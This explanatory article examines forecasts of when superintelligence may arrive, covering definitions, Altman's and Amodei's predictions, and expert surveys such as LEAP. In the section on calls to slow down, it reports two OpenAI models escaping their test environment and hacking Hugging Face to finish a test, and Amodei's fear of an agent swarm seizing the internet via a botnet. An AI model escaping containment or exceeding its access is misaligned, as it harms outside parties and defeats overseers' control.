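# When superintelligence might arrive, and whether it needs a research breakthrough

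## What counts as superintelligence, a timeline and a breakthrough

Superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, requiring only that AI match humans across most cognitive work. As of December 2026, no AI system is generally agreed to be superintelligent, and forecasts of when one will arrive range from 2027 to late this century.

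Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology. Many people who follow the field think superintelligence requires a breakthrough, while others expect steady improvements to today's methods to be enough. The rest of the spread arises because forecasters put dates on different events and summarise similar beliefs with different numbers.

### Definitions and dates

The term AGI has never had one meaning. METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions from a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes a 1997 definition that covers systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that people who seem to agree on the term differ on whether AGI must match humans or exceed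 them, whether it must do most tasks or all of them, and whether the test is economic value or the ability to learn new things efficiently.

These differences can move a date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those asked about occupations had first answered a series of questions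 on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Either difference might have mattered, and some respondents may have pictured physical work in one case and not in the other.

A similar gap shows up on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions. During 2026, its median date was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. Forecasters also predicted how long superintelligence would take to follow the weakly general system, with a median of 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians do not strictly add up, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question (357, against some 1,900 for general AI), so there may be no forecaster who expects superintelligence before general AI. The mismatch is still a good reason not to build a timeline by adding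 separate forecasts together.

Under a loose enough definition, the date may already have passed. The writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra disagreed because the model still failed at useful cognitive work such as running a vending machine at a profit. A strict definition puts the date later. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, reserves "ASI" for a system that outperforms large organisations of experts. Its example is tens of thousands of specialists working together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would have to reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. An AI could outperform every individual expert, and so count as superintelligent in the usual sense,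 without meeting that standard.

### How to read a forecast

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some defined level, but people use the term for forecasts of different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including the creation of a system with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

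Once the event is fixed, a careful forecast spreads probability over many dates. Suppose that a forecaster holds the following beliefs about superintelligence (the numbers are invented):

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
| 2030 | 9% | 42% |
| 2031 | 7% | 49% |
| 2032 | 6% | 55% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 75% |
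| 2041–2100 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, but this forecaster sees a 78% chance that superintelligence will *not* have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the date by which arrival is 50% likely, falls early in 2032. The 25th percentile falls in 2029 and the 75th at the end of 2040. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come very late, and the long tail of late dates pulls the median past the mode.

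Newspapers have confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI research take off in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year, but that the lead author's median had moved later by the time of publication. AI Futures Project's post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians for AGI at that date as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. When the group released new forecasts some months later, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers compared the old most likely year with a new figure based on medians, which overstated how far the authors had changed their minds. The same post also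 distinguishes a model's output from what the forecaster believes after allowing for the model's faults. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for AI that outdoes top experts was a year and a half earlier than his model's.

Most forecasts also depend on a condition. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow the work down could accept every technical judgement in that forecast and still give a later date.

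Sometimes the condition attached to a forecast changes the headline number. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel of experts' forecasts for a demanding kind of AGI: a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. They thought arrival before 2100 was 80% likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Without the assumption, the median is years later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This correction is rough because it treats the panel's typical answers as one person's beliefs.

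### How current models work

Whether current methods will suffice depends on what one takes them to be. Four ingredients matter most.

Developers begin by pretraining a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that error less likely. Most leading models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that lets the model pick out the parts of its input that matter most for each prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a pretraining run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For most of the past decade, progress came chiefly from scaling, which means using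 more computing power and data with largely the same methods.

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it good at particular things. The model attempts a task, receives a reward if it does well, and its weights shift towards whatever earned the reward. The reward can come from human judges or, if the task is verifiable, from a program. A task is verifiable if a computer can check the result, as it can with a formal proof or with code that has tests. Automatic checking is cheap and can run continuously, so a model can practise on verifiable tasks at a scale that no team of human graders could match. Much valuable work, such as writing a business plan or choosing a research topic, has no such checker. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is how far skill carries over from checkable work to the rest.

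Models also perform better when they use more computing power to answer. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which lets it break a problem into parts and compare possible answers. In July 2025, experimental models of this kind from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from computing at the time of use, and less from size alone.

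An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a goal, the model chooses an action such as running a program or opening a web page, and the software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new input. The loop repeats until the job is done. An agent can keep notes in a file, but its weights usually stay the same while it works, so it does not get better at a job over months as an employee does. Researchers call the ability to improve in this way continual learning.

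### The breakthrough argument

People who doubt that superintelligence is near often reason as follows:

1. Current methods will not suffice.
2. Nobody knows what is missing.
3. Unknown discoveries take a long time.
4. So superintelligence is far off.

Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a short version of the argument that language models can never reach AGI, that the field needs a "new paradigm", and that AGI is therefore too distant to worry about. A new paradigm here means a change of method as large as the move to transformers or, before that, to deep learning (training many-layered networks).

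In this form, the argument's dates depend entirely on the claim that unknown discoveries take a long time. Someone can accept that current methods fall short and that nobody knows what is missing, yet still expect superintelligence soon, because not knowing what the missing piece is also means not knowing how close anyone is to finding it. Past discoveries don't provide a single waiting time to forecast from. Alexander's list of landmarks on the way to today's models has a gap of 43 years between multi-layer networks (1967) and modern deep learning (2010), but only two years between chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models trained to reason at length (2024).

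The opening premise is also ambiguous, since "current methods" can mean two things. On the narrow reading, *scaling alone* will not suffice, so today's recipe with only more computing power and data will fall short of superintelligence. On the broad reading, *the present research programme* will not suffice, even with the inventions it normally produces.

The narrow claim is fairly easy to accept, but it is little help in predicting dates, because no leading company relies on scaling alone. Long chains of reasoning were an invention that arrived while the companies were scaling, and smaller inventions arrive all the time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, a rate that compounds to a factor of 243 over five years. They attribute most of this to the accumulation of many small changes,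 and only a minor part to rare breakthroughs like the transformer. Reaching the same performance with less computing is not the same as gaining a new ability, so these figures do not show that the research programme will reach superintelligence. They do show that forecasts which assume methods will stay the same are unrealistic.

The argument that superintelligence is far off needs the broad claim, which is much harder to support than the narrow one. Evidence that a bigger copy of today's model would still lack some ability supports only the narrow claim. Two people can also expect the same future but describe it in opposite terms. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning among the active research areas within the current paradigm, and they see some theoretical grounds, which they call inconclusive, for thinking the paradigm could reach superintelligence. Someone else may regard continual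 learning as the breakthrough the field lacks, so if a laboratory solved it next year, both could say they had been right.

Such a dispute could be settled if those who say a breakthrough is needed named the missing ability and the evidence that would show AI had gained it. For example, someone might say, "Language models will not replace office workers until they can learn on the job, and I will accept that they can when a model that has spent six months in a job does it as well as a person who has spent six months in it." A company could run that trial and get a clear result. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues made a forecast that is about as easy to check. In 2023, they estimated that AI was 27 years away from solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which means 2050.

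Someone who says superintelligence needs a breakthrough, but doesn't say which one, may well be right. But no result can count against the claim. After each advance, they can reply that the essential thing is still missing, and if superintelligence did arrive, they could call whatever came just before it the breakthrough. For the same reason, the claim can't support any particular date. At most, it is a reason to put more probability on late arrival.

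Many claims fall in between. Genewein and colleagues identify continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear practical limits of today's models, but not how much improvement would be enough. A specific claim can also fail without superintelligence being any nearer, if the missing ability was never the real obstacle. Its proponents may then fairly name another obstacle once or twice, but if a long run of obstacles were each overcome soon after being named, that would be a reason to trust the next one less.

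## What Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who used to work there, is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both have said that superintelligence, or something close to it, could arrive within a few years. Their views are worth hearing because they can see models that the public cannot, but they also call for caution because both men lead companies that depend on investors' money. Neither attaches a probability to the forecasts below. They use phrases such as "a few thousand days" or "as early as 2026", so one has to work out what each man was claiming before judging whether he was right.

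### Altman's forecasts

In September 2024, Altman wrote on his personal blog that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", though he added that it might take longer (Morris, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, 2024). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032, and four thousand is September 2035. OpenAI had already suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, according to the public notes of the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

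In the post, which Lockwood quotes, Altman's reason was that deep learning had worked and "got predictably better with scale". Researchers can predict fairly well how much a model's errors in predicting text will fall as computing power grows. But nobody knows what level of error corresponds to superintelligence, so predictable improvement doesn't by itself give a date.

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME reported that the company was also beginning to turn its attention to superintelligence. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI thinks it knows how to build artificial general intelligence* reported a much nearer forecast from the same post, that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". About two weeks later, a rumour spread on X that OpenAI had secretly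 achieved AGI, and *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Altman told people to calm down. By August he was saying that "AGI" was not a useful term, and *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) found the same change of tone across the industry.

Sam Altman gave two different dates in a September 2025 interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes both in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. Altman said he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". He thus thought such models were nearly certain by 2030, so his median must have been earlier. He also said that in "another couple of years", which would be late 2027, it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific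 discoveries that humans cannot make on their own. To him, that would start to feel like "something we could properly call superintelligence".

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. No other speaker gave such an aggressive timeline, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. Later coverage has attached the year 2028 to this forecast, as in The News' headline *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026). But Altman used that date for a different prediction, that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them. Because this prediction is about total capacity, many millions of copies of a merely competent model could make it true even if none of them were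 smarter than a person.

He described superintelligence as something that would, at some point in its development, do a better job than the chief executives of many companies and do "better research than our best scientists". He also said that he could be wrong. The "early versions" presumably need not meet that description yet, and he did not say what they would have to do.

As evidence, Altman told journalists after the speech that an OpenAI model had solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems with no published proofs. He also said that some models had independently produced new results in theoretical physics. These results bear on whether AI can make discoveries, but they are much weaker evidence that it can run a company. Two other leaders of the field had questioned at the same summit whether current designs can reach even AGI. Altman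 said that OpenAI was converting some of the biggest sceptics, though "maybe not some of the ones from today".

OpenAI has also set target dates for building an AI researcher. In a livestream in October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He said of the 2028 target, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

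Altman's New Delhi forecast of a couple of years from February 2026 puts the first superintelligence in early 2028, at about the same time as the "legitimate" automated researcher in the research goal. This is odd, because the researcher sounds much more modest. Altman may expect it to lead to superintelligence almost at once, or he may be using "superintelligence" as a grander name for much the same system.

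Altman's later statements are bolder and harder to check. In July 2026, he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), described the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, setting off rapid progress that may be hard to control. In August, Altman told a TIME reporter that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Lockwood quotes this passage from Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026).

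OpenAI's account a few weeks later was more restrained than the podcast remark. The company reported progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn) and admitted that it did not know how to achieve the full version safely. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), its researchers were giving agents longer and harder tasks but rarely high-level planning, so people still mostly chose what to work on.

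Between September 2024 and February 2026, Altman moved his date for superintelligence earlier, from 2030 or later to about 2028. But the first forecast was for "superintelligence" and the second was for "early versions" of it, so some of the change may come from a lower bar.

### Altman on breakthroughs

Most of what Altman has said implies that reaching AGI doesn't require a large discovery. In a November 2024 interview that Lockwood quotes, he said "We basically know what to go do" and that part of the job was "using current models in creative ways". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has gone further. In an interview that Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he was asked about the long debate over how far text models can go. He answered that "it is going to go to AGI" and called the question definitively settled. These statements are all about AGI. Altman has been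 more willing to give a date for superintelligence than to describe how to reach it.

Altman does expect further inventions. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, quoted Altman's reply when asked which neglected area of AI might suddenly take off. Altman was betting that there is "another new architecture to find", with a gain as big as the transformer's over the network design that came before it, and he thought that models were finally smart enough to help find it. Such an architecture would be a new paradigm in the sense used above. But his bet doesn't imply that AI will stall without one. If today's models help find the next design, the present research programme will have produced it, so someone who holds this view has no reason to expect superintelligence later.

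Altman appeared to say the opposite in a quotation that the technology site TechRadar published on 20 August 2026, as part of a daily series. In its headline, TechRadar quoted him as saying "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough" and added its own description, "a blunt reality check on the path to superintelligent AI". Beneath the headline, the site wrote that fundamental improvements to AI might not come for a while.

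TechRadar's *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* shows that when Altman said nobody could get there without a breakthrough, he meant a breakthrough in energy, not in AI research. He was speaking in January 2024 at a Bloomberg event during the World Economic Forum in Davos, and his next sentence was "It motivates us to go invest more in fusion." He meant that supplying enough electricity for AI would require a cheaper or more plentiful source of power. Altman had already invested in Helion Energy, a company trying to build fusion reactors.

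Energy could still delay superintelligence. If data centres can't get the power they need, companies will train and run fewer large models, whatever methods they use. But a power shortage is evidence about how fast the industry can grow, not about whether language models lack some essential ability. Cutting the second sentence also removed the word "fusion", which specified the breakthrough and let anyone check whether it had happened. The shortened quotation fits every theory of what AI is missing. It doesn't belong in a collection of statements by company leaders that a breakthrough in AI is needed.

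Altman made the 2030 forecast in his *Die Welt* interview five months before the New Delhi speech. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on the interview, which introduces the forecast as possibly Altman's boldest yet, is dated June 2026, but according to a note at the end, a version first ran in September 2025. A reader who went by the June date would think that Altman had moved his forecast from 2028 to 2030 after the speech.

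### Amodei's forecasts and his reasons

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In his late-2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that it could come "as early as 2026". According to Lockwood, he expected such a model to be millions of times cheaper to run than to train, so the data centre that had trained it could then run many copies of it as a "country of geniuses". In January 2025 he wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

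A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he suspected AI able to do most or all jobs would exist in "much less than 5 years". Semafor took the essay to mean that such AI could be two years away, in early 2028. Amodei's dates have therefore stayed about the same or slipped a little while Altman's have moved earlier, and by early 2026 their forecasts were nearly the same. The comparison is loose because "most likely" is a stronger claim than "could be".

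Amodei's January 2025 forecast gives one clue to why he thinks current methods will be enough. The requirements he lists are millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, both of which a company can obtain. He lists no discovery, although he did not explicitly say that none would be needed. He also argues from the speed of progress so far. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and he reports similar gains in other fields such as biology and physics. If the trend continues, he expects AI to become better than people at essentially everything.

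Amodei's argument is an extrapolation, and its weak point is the word "everything". Programs can check code, so one would expect fast progress in coding even if progress elsewhere were slow. The gains in biology and physics help his case to the extent that they come from work no program can check. Critics can also reply that some abilities, like learning on the job, do not show up in these trends because models barely have them yet. Neither objection shows that the extrapolation fails, but fast progress in coding does not imply equally fast progress in every kind of work.

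By September 2026, Amodei was giving a different reason for fast progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, driven mainly by its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR later reached a similar view from Anthropic's internal data, which seemed to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This explanation weakens the usual objection that scaling alone will not suffice, because Amodei's case now rests on AI speeding up the whole research programme, including its inventions.

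### The call to slow down

In that essay, Amodei mainly argued that we "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He was worried by the acceleration and by an incident that July. While OpenAI was testing two of its models, they escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, apparently to find material that would help them complete the test. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

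Amodei's plan had three steps and did not include a halt to training. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

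In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also acknowledged that Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued more bluntly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and inducing others to do the same.

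Amodei's call for a slowdown makes his forecasts harder to test, because a slowdown would delay what he predicted. If governments and companies did what he asks, powerful AI might arrive in 2029, and he could fairly say that his 2026–2027 window had been right about the technology. So far, there has been little slowdown to excuse a missed forecast. President Trump rejected the idea, and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI did stop training its newest model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold in September, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Delays of that size could postpone powerful AI by weeks or months, but hardly by years.

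### How the forecasts have held up

Most of these forecasts have not come due.

| Date | Forecast | Due | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | 2030 at the earliest | Open |
| Late 2024 | Amodei: powerful AI "as early as 2026" | No end date | Has not arrived, but the wording allows for that |
| January 2025 | Altman: agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Half right |
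| January 2025 | Amodei: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, "most likely" in 2026–2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2025 | Altman: discoveries beyond unaided humans "very plausible" in a couple of years | About September 2027 | Open, and looking good |
| September 2025 | Altman: "very surprised" if there are no models that do what people cannot | 2030 | Open |
| October 2025 | Altman: intern-level research assistant "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own judgement |
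| October 2025 | Altman: "legitimate AI researcher", as a goal | March 2028 | Open |
| February 2026 | Altman: early superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away | About February 2028 | Open |
| August 2026 | Altman: an internal system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Open for 26 more days |
| September 2026 | Amodei: a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Open |

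Altman said that in 2025 AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change the output of companies. Agents did join the workforce that year, at least in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates coding agents that could write and edit whole files on their own to 2025–2026. The forecast about company output looks too early. Even at OpenAI, which had every reason to use agents heavily, researchers' use of them was still climbing between January and August 2026, by which point the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices. Because Altman said only "may", his forecast could not strictly have failed, but he was right that agents would start doing work and probably some months early about their effects.

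The research intern forecast is the clearest success. In the month Altman had named, OpenAI announced that it had a system able to carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a reasonable description of an intern's work, but OpenAI published it when it announced the result. Altman had said only "intern-level" in the livestream, so the company was left to judge whether it had met its own forecast. Someone who thinks a good intern should come up with an occasional research idea could count the forecast as missed.

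Altman's test in *Die Welt* was whether AI could make discoveries that humans cannot make on their own. Alberto cites the 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-open question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign of how far ahead the leading American companies are. People had worked on the problem for generations without success, but that does not quite show that they *could not* have solved it, so whether the forecast came true early will be open to argument. Superintelligence by Altman's standard may already be starting to appear, but one kind of discovery is nowhere near enough to meet the broader definition used here.

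Amodei's phrase "as early as 2026" gives an earliest date but no latest one. If the year ends without powerful AI, he will not have been wrong, though anyone who took 2026 as his central expectation will have been misled. In November he described AI as surpassing people in "domain after domain", which suggests that some domains are left and that powerful AI has not yet arrived. He committed himself to much more in his January 2025 forecast, where he said "most likely" and gave an end date. That forecast can be properly tested when the date arrives in a little over a year.

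In an August 2026 interview, summarised in Chinese by Huxiu in *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), Altman recalled expecting GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to upend the software industry immediately. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He blamed the economy's "inertia" and concluded that everyone had been too optimistic about timing.

### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

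Altman's 2024 forecast appeared while OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion, as TechSpot noted at the time. By early 2026 the company was reportedly seeking another $100 billion, at a valuation of $830 billion. Forbes India's profile *Sam Altman* calls him "something of an AI carnival barker" whose predictions have to come true to justify that valuation and the wider bets on AI. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he would not profit directly from a higher share price. But he does benefit if the company can pay for its data centres, and the prospect of superintelligence in 2028 makes that money much easier to raise.

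Amodei's position was more awkward, because he called for a slowdown, which might put investors off, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had already submitted a draft filing to the US regulator, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In early November it was planning a sale later that month that could be the largest ever. A warning that AI may soon be able to take over the internet is also a claim about how powerful the product is, and Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the share sale. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested a different motive, that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei wrote that a *coordinated* slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing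 commercial advantage", which means the leading companies would keep their lead.

If salesmanship can explain both a boast and a warning, then calling a forecast salesmanship doesn't help much in judging whether it is true. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more useful, such as Altman's remark that OpenAI may totally fail at its 2028 goal and his admission about GPT-4. The interrupted training runs are stronger evidence because they lost OpenAI money and time, but they are evidence that it took the danger seriously, not that superintelligence will arrive in 2028.

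Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI and its risks at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies developing them. The heads of those companies would then be more optimistic than experts in general, even if they were sincere and had nothing to sell. This probably partly explains why their dates are decades earlier than the median in surveys of researchers. It can't be the full explanation, because some independent forecasters, such as Lifland and his co-authors, also give dates around 2027 and 2028.

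The case for listening to Altman and Amodei is that they know things outsiders don't. Altman has said that OpenAI built models more advanced than GPT-5 but could not release them because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's researchers saw private data at Anthropic for about eleven weeks and judged that the company's public risk report "overall understates" how much progress was speeding up. People who relied on that report would have expected slower progress than insiders did, which is a counterexample to the assumption that companies always exaggerate.

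However, inside knowledge helps mainly with short-term forecasts. A chief executive who has seen the next model knows roughly what the public will be using in a few months, but not what a model three generations later will be able to do, because nobody has trained it. The two clearest results in Altman's record fit this pattern. He was right, at least on OpenAI's terms, about what his own company's systems would do eleven months later. He knew GPT-4 as well as anyone, but was still wrong about what the rest of the economy would do with it. These are only two cases, but they suggest giving real weight to the leaders' forecasts about their own systems over the next year or so, and much less to their forecasts about the arrival of superintelligence or its effects on the world.

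Altman's forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026 is within that range. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to check, because the system would be unreleased and the forecast depends on what Altman would call AGI. In September he promised that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give independent evaluators employee-like access. If they are in place by January, they could at least report what the system can do.

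## What surveys of researchers and forecasters found

Several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters when AI will match or surpass people. The typical answer is decades later than Altman's or Amodei's. But the survey results also differ by decades, partly because of how the questions were worded.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most carefully designed of these surveys is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: computer scientists who study AI, economists, people in the AI industry, and researchers at policy organisations. The institute looked for people a government might consult, such as much-cited authors and technical staff at leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters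 (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a tournament held by a US intelligence research agency.

The institute surveys the same people every month and plans to continue for at least three years. If the median date moves, the institute can check whether individuals changed their minds or different people answered. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, which is a lot for opinion research. Each forecasting question has rules for deciding the result, and panellists' pay depends partly on their accuracy. But the payments can do little to improve forecasts about the middle of the century, because nobody can score those for decades.

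In the first wave, in summer 2025, panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult scientific problems.
- In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days and write novels that publishers would accept with normal editing.
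- In the "rapid" one, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days, and a single agent can write a prize-worthy novel.

The rapid scenario is closest to what the company leaders predict. On average, the experts gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

Murphy and colleagues originally reported the 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had instead asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each description in December 2030. For example, an expert might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. That expert should answer 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77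 × 0.2). On the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% thinks rapid progress is only about 4% likely.

Some panellists probably answered the simpler question anyway, as one superforecaster admitted doing, so nobody can convert the 23% into a probability. The institute has corrected its report but defended the unusual question, saying it can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

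A commenter on titotal's post added that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress than that still had to choose "slow", and starting from that scenario may have drawn them towards faster answers. In other respects the slow scenario already looks too cautious. It describes AI as rarely solving difficult mathematical problems, which is no longer true after the results of 2026.

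The institute asked about AGI more directly in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used the demanding definition quoted earlier and again asked panellists to predict the panel's opinion, this time the year when more than half of its members would agree that AGI existed. On the condition that AGI arrives this century, the experts' median year was 2050, and superforecasters gave 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80% chance that it arrives this century, times a 25% chance that, if so, it arrives by 2039).

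This fits badly with a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The rapid scenario demands more than the AGI definition in several ways. It includes robots that can fix the plumbing, and it requires AI to cost no more than a human professional, while the AGI definition allows five times as much. So it should be less likely by 2030 than AGI is by 2039. Panellists only had to pick the closest description, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the mismatch is still a good reason to think that the original report overstated the experts' confidence in rapid progress.

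In the same wave, the institute repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists used a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, average ratings rose modestly over nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Waves 9 and 10 dealt mainly with subjects other than timelines. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports wave 9, which covered catastrophes and cybercrime. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports wave 10, which covered benefits, including a possible ten-year rise in life expectancy.

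### The AAAI question about scaling

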